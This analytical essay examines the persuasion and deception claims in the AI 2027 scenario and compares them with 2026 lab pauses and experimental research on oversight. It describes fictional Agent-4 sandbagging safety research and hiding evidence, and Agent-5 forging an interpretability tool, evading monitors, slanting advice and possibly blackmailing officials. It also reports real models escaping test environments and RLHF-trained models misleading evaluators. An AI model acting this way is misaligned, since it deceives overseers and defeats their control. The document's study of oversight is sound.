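Other differences would make Agent-5's job harder. Participants in the experiments were paid for their attention, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. Officials have advisers, rivals and journalists to argue it, and can end the call. Vargiu and Nai warn that real politics is full of competing messages and that people can avoid sources they dislike. Officials also tend to know more about their subjects than the public does. In the contest with human experts, the AI's lead was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less.

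Existing relationships could help either humans or AIs persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the listener already knows and trusts. In December 2027, a general's colleague of twenty years has the advantage of familiarity and trust over Agent-5, but by the middle of 2028 Agent-5 may have some of it too.

Stakes are probably the largest difference between the experiments and the scenario. A participant suffers no consequences for agreeing too readily with a statement about British policy, while an official who gives an AI too much freedom could lose a career or, in the scenario, everything. That gives the official good reason to think harder and ask someone else. But high stakes also frighten people into acting, and the officials in AI 2027 have a rival two months behind them. No experiment here shows which effect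 would be stronger.

Current AI models have superhuman persuasion in a narrow sense, since they beat every group of experts that Hackenburg and colleagues tested when both worked under nearly the same conditions. Those groups did not include politicians, negotiators or lobbyists, so the experiments don't show how much better or worse the models are than the typical corporate lobbyist in the authors' claim. They also don't show that an AI can reliably control a determined decision-maker. Even when the AI ran at full speed, nobody argued back and little was at stake, 52% of the people who started out opposed were not won over.

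## Why does the Oversight Committee vote to keep Agent-4 running?

The Oversight Committee keeps Agent-4 running because the evidence against it is incomplete and DeepCent is close behind. People make all the arguments that AI 2027 reports on both sides, and the scenario never shows Agent-4 addressing the Committee. Agent-4 still influences the vote, because it has been hiding evidence that might have settled the matter.

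### From the warning signs to the vote

The first warning comes in September 2027 from a test for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (research on giving AIs the goals their developers intend). Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage its own work.

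The second warning comes from probes that give a rough reading of what a model is thinking about. They show Agent-4 thinking a lot about deception and AI takeover. Its work on safety research is an innocent reason to think about these topics, but the thoughts also turn up during unrelated work.

The safety team has also made some models misaligned on purpose and found that its methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. This shows that OpenBrain could easily miss a scheming AI, but not that Agent-4 is one. Less worried colleagues reply that the probes and tests often give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in a secure datacentre.

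Some invented numbers show how much this reply concedes. Suppose a Committee member starts with a 20% suspicion that Agent-4 is scheming. Warnings like these would appear 90% of the time if it were, and 45% of the time if it were not. After seeing them, the member should put the chance at

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

A one-in-three chance is inconclusive, but it is alarming when the danger is an AI takeover. Inconclusive evidence is a reason to continue only if the people who are worried have to prove their case. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that OpenBrain has assumed since April that they do, because its methods "seem to work well enough in practice".

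The researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo. The safety team then asks the company, in a series of tense meetings, to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper also reports that Agent-4 could persuade people, automate most white-collar jobs and help make biological weapons. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House is already nervous about how fast AI is moving and worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, so it expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest, so the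 leaders who hesitated in September now help decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The worried researchers tell the Committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

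The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain carries on at almost full speed. This proposal, made by a human, is the most skilful persuasion in the episode because it lets nervous members vote to continue while feeling that the Committee has done something about the risk.

In the race ending, the Committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 running. OpenBrain changes the Spec, its written rules for how its AIs should behave, and does a bit of retraining. The warning signs disappear, and the leaders are too easily convinced that the danger is gone. In August, OpenBrain and the government had agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where someone detected something suspicious, but nobody uses it in the race ending.

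### The same committee votes the other way

In the slowdown ending, the Committee hears the same briefing and votes 6–4 to slow down. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two need to change sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the result to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. Agent-4 is no less persuasive than in the other ending. Nobody finds proof before the vote, and the researchers catch Agent-4 lying only afterwards.

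The authors therefore treat the decision as a close one that humans could make either way, though not with equal odds. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then returned to the vote and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. The 6–4 split in both endings is probably a storytelling choice, and it isn't evidence of how a real committee would divide.

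The slowdown ending also shows that the argument for continuing was only partly right. As its supporters warned, slowing down loses OpenBrain its lead, which is gone by December. But they were wrong that only sabotage or a treaty could make up for a slowdown. In August the White House had drawn up a plan to take computing power from other American companies and give it to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. In the slowdown ending the President does roughly this, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. Nobody mentions the plan in the reported briefing. An official who knew about it could have weakened the main argument for continuing without unusual eloquence.

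### What Agent-4 contributes

The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial partly because it does most of its safety research properly and holds back only on the small part that might expose it. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of the company's daily business. The safety team is therefore asking OpenBrain to switch off the system that protects it from Chinese spies, months after those spies stole Agent-2.

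Agent-3 may have made things worse without plotting anything. When staff asked it about the AI race in the spring, it told them that current methods seemed to be working well so far, which was what they wanted to hear.

The Committee would probably vote the same way if Agent-4 were only as persuasive as a human lobbyist, or even if it could not talk to the Committee at all. Agent-4 could still hide its research and run the company's security, and DeepCent would still be two months behind. The vote might go differently if Agent-4 were bad at hiding things. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch scheming like Agent-4's, in which case there would be no memo and perhaps no vote, and OpenBrain would carry on.

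Agent-4 does surprisingly little to influence a vote that could end its plans. One reader objected that an AI in charge of security could plant a way to escape, let a rival steal it, or leak embarrassing facts about cautious Committee members. An author replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, and that escaping or hacking its way out would be very risky. Players in the group's tabletop exercises had not tried these ideas either. The author accepted that the objection might make the slowdown ending less likely. More political skill might therefore have improved Agent-4's chances in a close vote, though the race ending does not require it.

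### How companies reacted in 2026

In 2026, AI developers also had to decide whether to stop after their agents misbehaved. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, says this incident had shown the growing risks, as had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

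OpenAI paused training again in late September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that by October 23 the company had resumed training its most advanced models, this time without internet access. OpenAI had already reduced its training systems' connections to the internet after July. When it set AI agents to attack the remaining connections, they found weaknesses in almost every service.

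OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The day before publishing that, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

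Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He promised to extend the delay if safety work fell behind, and wrote that no incident had prompted it, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

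These decisions are evidence against the scenario's picture of competitive pressure, in which the OpenBrain leaders who vote to continue do not accept even a short halt. Both companies stopped some work while rivals were close. Amodei estimated that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could therefore use up much of a lead over an American rival.

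But OpenAI's two training pauses followed agents that had visibly done something wrong, in one case to an outside victim. Agent-4 has attacked nobody and is careful not to give people that kind of reason to stop it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer match because it rested on internal tests, but it was about a release. OpenBrain has never released Agent-4, and the Committee is voting on whether the company may keep using it internally. Exame, citing Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed whether to keep future models inside the laboratories. That would not remove the danger if it comes from an AI helping to build its successor.

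Anthropic's new 14-day rule deals with this problem more directly. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and alignment work are exempt. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does most of its scheming in plain sight because making Agent-5 loyal to itself looks very like ordinary alignment research, so it could continue much of that work under the exemption. OpenBrain is also making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, so waiting two weeks would then mean giving up far more progress than it does now.

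Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which describes the 14-day rule, doubts how much the training delay hurt Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and its new products still arrived in November. The delay was also not news when Amodei announced it, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where it also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Still, a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something.

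OpenAI's return to training somewhat resembles the chief executive's compromise, since both strengthen safeguards and then continue the work, but OpenAI stopped first. OpenAI relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Cutting off the internet restricts what a misaligned model can do but does not fix the misalignment.

### The argument about China

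The argument that wins in the race ending was common in Washington in 2026, and officials didn't need an AI to give it to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Later that month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

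AI companies make a version of this argument too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. But when he announced the November delay in training Anthropic's latest model, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him and also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its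 models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to raise its rivals' standards, and that this encourages them to race too. A joint pause would ease this problem, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed one with his staff in September. But Siddiqui (2026) writes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might find it hard to agree.

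Competition between American companies could put more pressure on a real committee than on the one in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's domestic rivals are well behind. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. The scenario also reconsiders whether OpenBrain would simply shut Agent-4 down after learning that it was misaligned. But AI Futures Project does not think competition makes delay impossible. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

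The government's part in the vote is harder to judge from 2026. In AI 2027, the White House creates the Committee because it does not trust OpenBrain to control itself, but in the autumn of 2026 the companies were more willing to slow down than the administration. AI 2027 does not specify how the Committee's officials vote, but if they shared Bessent's view, they would probably be among the six who vote to continue.

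## How does Agent-5 get the Committee to give it more freedom?

Agent-5 gets more freedom mainly by controlling what the Oversight Committee knows about it. It hides the signs of its disloyalty and forges proof that its thoughts are harmless, then offers the members things they already want, so it hardly needs to be eloquent.

### The month after the vote

In November 2027, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 inside the company "after some debate on alignment and control issues". AI 2027 does not describe this debate, although letting Agent-5 run at all may be a bigger step than anything the Committee approves afterwards.

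OpenBrain still has older AIs watching the new one. But Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side, and Agent-2, which does most of the monitoring, is far too weak to do it well. Agent-3 would be better at it but costs more to run than Agent-5, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a worse AI. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system, and although people can still read all the code in the datacentre, they can't understand it.

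Agent-5 learns what worries the Committee from the company's email and internal messages. It predicts which evidence would make the members stop and keeps it from appearing. It also predicts what would make them trust it more, and produces that very quickly. Teams of Agent-5 copies build prototypes and visualisations of what it could do with more autonomy. It could run power plants and datacentres more efficiently, develop very profitable products and help OpenBrain deal with the federal bureaucracy. It could also work with the military to speed up defence research and carry out cyberattacks that China could not trace.

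The Committee members are jubilant, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas. The company keeps the monitoring system in place, which probably makes the decision feel safer than it is.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this a fairly easy persuasion task, partly because the Committee has already decided that things are probably fine and nothing has gone wrong since. But the Committee would have seen the same quiet month whether Agent-5 was loyal or waiting for a better moment. AI 2027 also points to China, where DeepCent has slipped from two months behind to three since the vote. The members feared losing the race in October but now think they can win it outright, which may be just as strong a reason to hurry.

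### The forged tool

Much of what the Committee sees is true. Agent-5 can do what the prototypes show, and China is close. But the prototypes are evidence of ability, and the members also need to know what Agent-5 intends, since a very capable AI may still intend harm.

Agent-5 fakes the evidence about its intentions. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fake interpretability tool (software meant to reveal what a model is thinking) that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign. In the scenario, people who suspect trickery sound like conspiracy theorists.

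Someone who receives a forged measurement starts from a false premise, and reasoning carefully from it only leads them more surely to the wrong conclusion. A bad argument is different because the listener can look for its flaw, even when the speaker is very good.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a Committee member thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent-5 is misaligned. She believes that the tool gives a benign reading for 95% of aligned models and only 10% of misaligned ones. When she sees a benign reading for Agent-5, she should lower her estimate to

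(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

Her arithmetic is right. But the tool would give Agent-5 a benign reading whatever it was thinking, so both percentages should have been 100%, and the estimate should have stayed at

(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2, or 20%.

The member's mistake was to trust the tool. The test cases could rule out a tool that didn't work, but this forgery worked on everything except Agent-5, so it would have passed just as a genuine tool would.

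She should have asked who built the tool. Suppose she thinks a misaligned Agent-5 would have a 50% chance of forging it, and an aligned one would never forge it. A misaligned Agent-5 would then get a benign reading 55% of the time (half of 100% plus half of 10%), and her estimate of the chance that Agent-5 is misaligned would fall only to about 13%. That is five times as high as 2.6%, and probably too high to justify the jubilation at the meeting.

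OpenBrain would have had trouble getting such a tool from anyone else. Agent-4 created Agent-5 by working out how its own mind operates, so by November the AIs understand interpretability much better than the company's staff do. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to the project, and some of them are already suspicious. When they ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it gives unnecessarily confusing answers and claims that the work is too complicated for humans. The lie is hard to catch because some of the work really is too complicated for them.

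Real companies have begun to depend on models in a slightly similar way. Because time was short, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to debug the software that was evaluating it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical reading of the company's report on the model, quotes Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises a related worry about a later model, whose evaluators were largely models from the same family and might share its assumptions. Neither case is evidence of tampering, but both suggest that a busy company might let an AI work on its own tests without needing to be persuaded.

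### Can people judge AI work they cannot check?

Experiments suggest that people often can't tell whether an AI's answer is right, especially when they hear only one side. Companies commonly train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that this training taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding correct answers directly made the models more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On one task, these models' explanations were less convincing, so evaluators more often said they were unsure.

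*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that were not instructed to deceive anyone. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common on a shopping-related test.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in a position rather like the Committee's. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves, and they earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

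| What participants saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and a case for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Only 25 people saw each version, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the one-sided explanation the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the text that the first model had produced while working on the problem as less helpful. The same preference for a clear story could lead people to trust a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts.

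How much an AI assistant helps people judge claims depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written sentences with help from another AI. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, people without help were right 69% of the time. Seeing the assistant's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73%. Also seeing its reasoning and verdict helped people when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate than they would have been alone, despite repeated warnings that it could mislead them. In a later round, after people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate overall.

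The Committee's situation is more dangerous because Agent-5 supplies the evidence, the interpretation and the tool. Plain search results are useful because readers can judge the sources for themselves. If the AI can also forge the sources, showing them without its verdict would not help much.

Another approach is to have a second AI argue against the first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about obscure scientific and technological subjects, where guessing would give 50% correct. Those who read a debate between two copies of an AI improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it, fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so its 16-point gain overstates the benefit. The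 final scores differ by about 9 points.

The Committee is closer to the second group, because nobody with abilities like Agent-5's is arguing the other side. Discussion among the members might not make up for this. Carro and colleagues found that combining several people's separate votes after a debate raised accuracy to 62.5%. In groups that then discussed the question, accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

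Other results are less encouraging about helping human judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people oversee a strong model and found no overall advantage over just consulting the model, though it was usually right, which left less room to improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Agent-5 is much further ahead of its overseers than any model in these experiments.

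Real safety researchers would know more than these participants, and they could ask for records of how the AI did its work as well as its finished case. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes tests in which Luo and colleagues looked for hidden faults in AI-produced research. Audits were 53.7% accurate with only the finished paper, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set, but 81.5% accurate with records of the work. By November, OpenBrain's staff have the records but cannot understand them, so they may be little better off than someone with only the paper.

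They are also short of time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that AI-driven research is short of the attention needed to decide which results to trust, and that human peer review catches fewer errors than people commonly assume. At OpenBrain, about ten alignment researchers face the output of 400,000 copies of Agent-5, and the company already ignores most of the researchers' memos.

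### How much of this is persuasion?

The Committee would probably approve much the same things if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a competent human lobbyist. Its presentation would be less polished, and it might answer hostile questions awkwardly, but the members would still see working prototypes and a tool that had passed every test, and they would still want to beat China.

Removing the deception would make a larger difference. The Committee was almost evenly split when it could see the warning signs. In November, those signs are gone, a new tool reassures the members, and they are jubilant. If the tool had shown Agent-5 planning against them, even a superb speaker would have struggled to get more autonomy that week. The November decision therefore passes the substitution test, but only for an AI with superhuman technical skill, and nobody has yet shown that an AI could build such a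 tool.

One could reply that persuasion includes anticipating how an audience will react. A good lobbyist finds out before a meeting which official is worried about jobs and leaves out the slide on automation. On this view, an Agent-5 with only a lobbyist's skill would also be worse at choosing what to hide.

Agent-5 might not need much more than human skill at predicting people to win over the Committee. The members spent October hearing exactly which signs the safety team found alarming, and Agent-5 can read what OpenBrain's staff wrote about them. A human lobbyist with access to the same messages could probably list most of the evidence that had to disappear, though he couldn't make it disappear or build the fake tool. There are also only a few members to predict, and most of them have already voted to continue once.

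The reply is strongest about the people who might examine the forgery. Agent-5 has to judge who will look closely, what they will test and whether anyone will listen if they object. An ordinary lobbyist could easily get one of these wrong. So on the wider definition of persuasion, the claim about a typical corporate lobbyist is probably too strong for November. Agent-5 would need to understand a few people unusually well, though it would still not need unusual skill in talking to them.

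## Why do the President and other officials come to rely on Agent-5?

Officials come to rely on Agent-5 mainly because it makes them better at their jobs, and because those who refuse it fall behind colleagues who use it. But the President makes his most important decision about the AI race before this reliance begins, and Agent-5 has no visible part in that decision.

### The President turns down a pause

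In November 2027, China's General Secretary wants a treaty to pause in both countries. DeepCent is three months behind, and he understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with evidence that the AIs may be misaligned. In response to his offer, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he nods and the race continues.

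Any lobbyist could have made this argument, and it persuades the President because the President already wants to win. It is also a poor argument. China is offering so much because it is behind, so America's lead makes good terms possible even as it makes a pause seem unnecessary. And winning the race helps America only if Americans control the AI that wins it, which the leaked memo had given them reason to doubt.

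In October, the people who want to continue argue that DeepCent is too close for OpenBrain to slow down, and a month later they argue that it is too far behind for OpenBrain to bother slowing down. Someone who accepts both arguments will never find a good time to stop. Even Bessent's real-world argument from 2026, that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, would not apply, since the Chinese are asking for a pause.

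Agent-5 may have contributed indirectly to the President's refusal. OpenBrain's leaders have taken strategic advice from AIs since June, and Agent-5's prototypes have just convinced the Oversight Committee that a decisive victory is possible. But a President could easily refuse without any AI influence, for instance because he doubted that anyone could check whether China had really paused.

### What Agent-5 does for officials, and to them

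From December, powerful officials can talk to Agent-5 directly. It explains complicated issues better than any human adviser and finds better ways for officials to reach their own goals. As its recommendations work, officials have more reason to follow the next one, just as they would with a human adviser. An AI with only a lobbyist's charm could earn the same deference if its advice were equally good.

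Charm matters more to how much time people spend with Agent-5. Over hours of daily video calls with its avatar, officials grow attached to it. They also tell it things, so a meeting can be useful to Agent-5 even if the official does all the talking. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that within a few months its copies will together know everything important in OpenBrain and the American government. Copies that handle classified material run on separate, secure computers and are specially trained to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has built in loopholes that let them pass on anything crucial.

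Once officials depend on Agent-5's advice, Agent-5 can slant it. If a minister asked whether independent inspectors should examine OpenBrain's datacentres, Agent-5 could give her four sound objections and leave out the best argument in favour, without saying anything false. This would take little eloquence, because she would trust it to have looked at both sides. In the story, critics notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests. They can't prove it, because any adviser has to leave something out, and other people ignore them.

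Agent-5 also trades favours. People on both sides of a possible deal talk to it privately, so it can spot deals that none of them would have found. AI 2027 suggests that Agent-5 may occasionally blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. The plot would hardly change without the blackmail.

### Why refusing is difficult

Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that people call them luddites if they object on principle and dinosaurs if they have more mundane reasons, though Agent-5 is always gracious about them. Both groups then lose to rivals who use it.

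An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Ann and Ben are competing for the same promotion. If both use Agent-5, or neither does, each has a 50% chance. If only one uses it, that person has a 90% chance. We count each percentage point as one point of benefit. We also suppose that each person's use of Agent-5 makes a later disaster a little more likely, which we count as a loss of 15 points for each of them.

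| | Ben refuses | Ben uses Agent-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann refuses** | Ann 50, Ben 50 | Ann −5, Ben 75 |
| **Ann uses Agent-5** | Ann 75, Ben −5 | Ann 20, Ben 20 |

If Ben refuses, Ann gets 75 by using it and 50 by refusing. If Ben uses it, Ann gets 20 by using it and −5 by refusing. She gains 25 points by using it whatever Ben does, and he faces the same choice. So they both use it and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each by refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

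Nobody has to persuade Ann of anything in this example. She can fully understand the danger and still use Agent-5, because refusing on her own would remove only her own share of the danger and would lower her chance of promotion by 40 points. She would refuse if she thought her own use would harm her more than that. Agent-5's reassurances and forged evidence could matter, but they only have to keep her from believing it would.

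The example assumes that better advice helps officials quickly, which may not be true in government. A senator with four years left in her term can safely ignore Agent-5 for a while, and promotions often depend more on loyalty or seniority than on good memos. AI 2027 has most senior officials trusting Agent-5 within a few months, which is probably too fast for rivalry alone to explain. Officials could also escape the dilemma by banning Agent-5 for everyone, but once most of them are using it, a ban would take away a tool they like, and somebody would have to campaign for it.

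### How much does a typical lobbyist achieve?

AI 2027 claims that a lobbyist of ordinary skill would be enough, but ordinary lobbyists usually fail when they want the government to change something. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 issues and found that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

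The issues were a random sample of what people were lobbying the federal government about, according to lecture slides by Baumgartner (2008). They involved 2,221 important advocates, 40% of them government officials. Endeavors, a university magazine, reported that the researchers interviewed more than 300 people about issues from 1999 to 2002 and then followed each issue for four years to see who won.

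The main obstacle was the existing policy. A new law needs the agreement of committees, both houses of Congress and usually the President, and any of them can stop it. People who support the existing policy have a much easier job. A Cato Institute book review notes that they often don't even have to mobilise when challenged. Marie Hojnacki, one of the book's authors, said in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* that every new administration underestimates how hard it is to change the status quo.

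Whether a typical lobbyist could do Agent-5's job therefore depends on whether the AI needs a new policy or only needs the existing one to continue.

| Step | Existing situation | What the AIs need |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 vote | OpenBrain already uses Agent-4 | No change |
| More autonomy in November | Agent-5 has limited freedom inside OpenBrain | A change, which one committee can approve |
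| China's offer of a pause | The race is under way | No change |
| Advising officials from December | Officials choose whose advice to take | Access, then no further change in policy |
| Public release in 2028 | OpenBrain restricts access | A change by the company, with official acceptance |
| Armed forces and economic zones in 2028 | People control weapons, and factories follow regulations | Large changes across many institutions |

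For most of late 2027, Agent-5 has an easier case to make than its critics, who need a treaty, a shutdown or a new law and face the obstacles that usually defeat lobbyists. In a note on an earlier chapter, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a similar reason why Congress and the courts do not intervene. They expect both to be too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

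The last row is much harder for the lobbyist claim to explain. The earlier illustration gave an AI with a lobbyist's skill a 0.8 chance at each of five turns, or about 33% overall. If we lower only the last turn to 0.4, roughly the success rate that Baumgartner and colleagues found, the overall chance falls to about 16%. That may be too pessimistic, since most of the 98 issues they studied were nothing like an arms race, and a frightened government can change policy quickly. Still, the drop suggests that the plot relies most heavily on fear of China in 2028, when Agent-5 needs the government to do something new.

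The finding about money is also limited, because none of the groups that Baumgartner and colleagues studied could give every important official a brilliant full-time assistant. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much 400,000 copies of Agent-5 would gain from their numbers.

### Lobbying as free help

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. This differs from the usual picture of a lobbyist as someone who changes a politician's mind or buys a vote.

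Suppose a senator wants to speed up the approval of new medicines. She also cares about farming and veterans, and her staff can work properly on only a few subjects at a time. A drug company's lobbyist gives her a draft bill, a summary of the research and a list of colleagues who might vote for it. Her opinion hasn't changed, but she does more about medicines because each hour she spends on them achieves more. The same help would be wasted on a senator who opposed the bill. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them, which would be odd if their job were to change minds. Other researchers have found that groups also target undecided legislators, so helping allies is probably only part of what lobbyists do.

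Agent-5 fits this model very well. An official with such a fast and able assistant can pursue goals he previously had no time for, without changing his mind about anything. If Agent-5 helps more with the projects that suit it, the government will drift toward Agent-5's goals while every official sincerely feels that he is following his own agenda.

A human lobbyist helps one side, but Agent-5 helps almost everyone who matters. On a tax bill, its help to one party might cancel out its help to the other, whereas all its users would lose something if Agent-5 were taken away. It is harder to explain why opposition legislators who said in October that stopping AI was their top priority would come around, because Hall and Deardorff's theory gives no reason to expect free help to convert them. But if they use Agent-5 to draft their bills, they are relying on it to work hard against its own interests.

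The same theory suggests why Congress might supervise Agent-5 poorly. Hall and Miler applied it to legislators who challenge decisions by government agencies. These challenges take a lot of effort, and legislators have little capacity and weak incentives to make them, so lobbyists do some of the work. A senator who wanted to investigate Agent-5 would need similar help from outsiders. Safety researchers are the natural candidates, but they work more slowly than Agent-5 and, by 2028, have little of their reputation left.

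Officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, and they start the conversations themselves. Lobbyists, by contrast, have to get a meeting before they can help anyone. A field experiment published in 2016 by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman shows how scarce an official's attention normally is. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices would be told that the visitors were donors. Senior officials attended more than three times as often when their office was told. The experiment measured only who came to the meeting, and a meeting doesn't guarantee a vote.

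### How readily do people follow AI advice?

Experiments on computer advice have had mixed results. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make estimates and forecasts, then let them revise their answers after seeing advice. Ordinary people moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. National security professionals gave the advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The officials in AI 2027 resemble these professionals more closely than they resemble the ordinary participants.

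Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described an opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). After people had watched an algorithm make mistakes, they often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better overall. One bad public error could therefore reduce trust in Agent-5 more than the same error would reduce trust in a human adviser. But Agent-5 rarely makes visible mistakes, and its users see months of good results. The experiments lasted minutes and involved narrow predictions rather than war or diplomacy, so they can't show how a general would treat an adviser that had been right for months.

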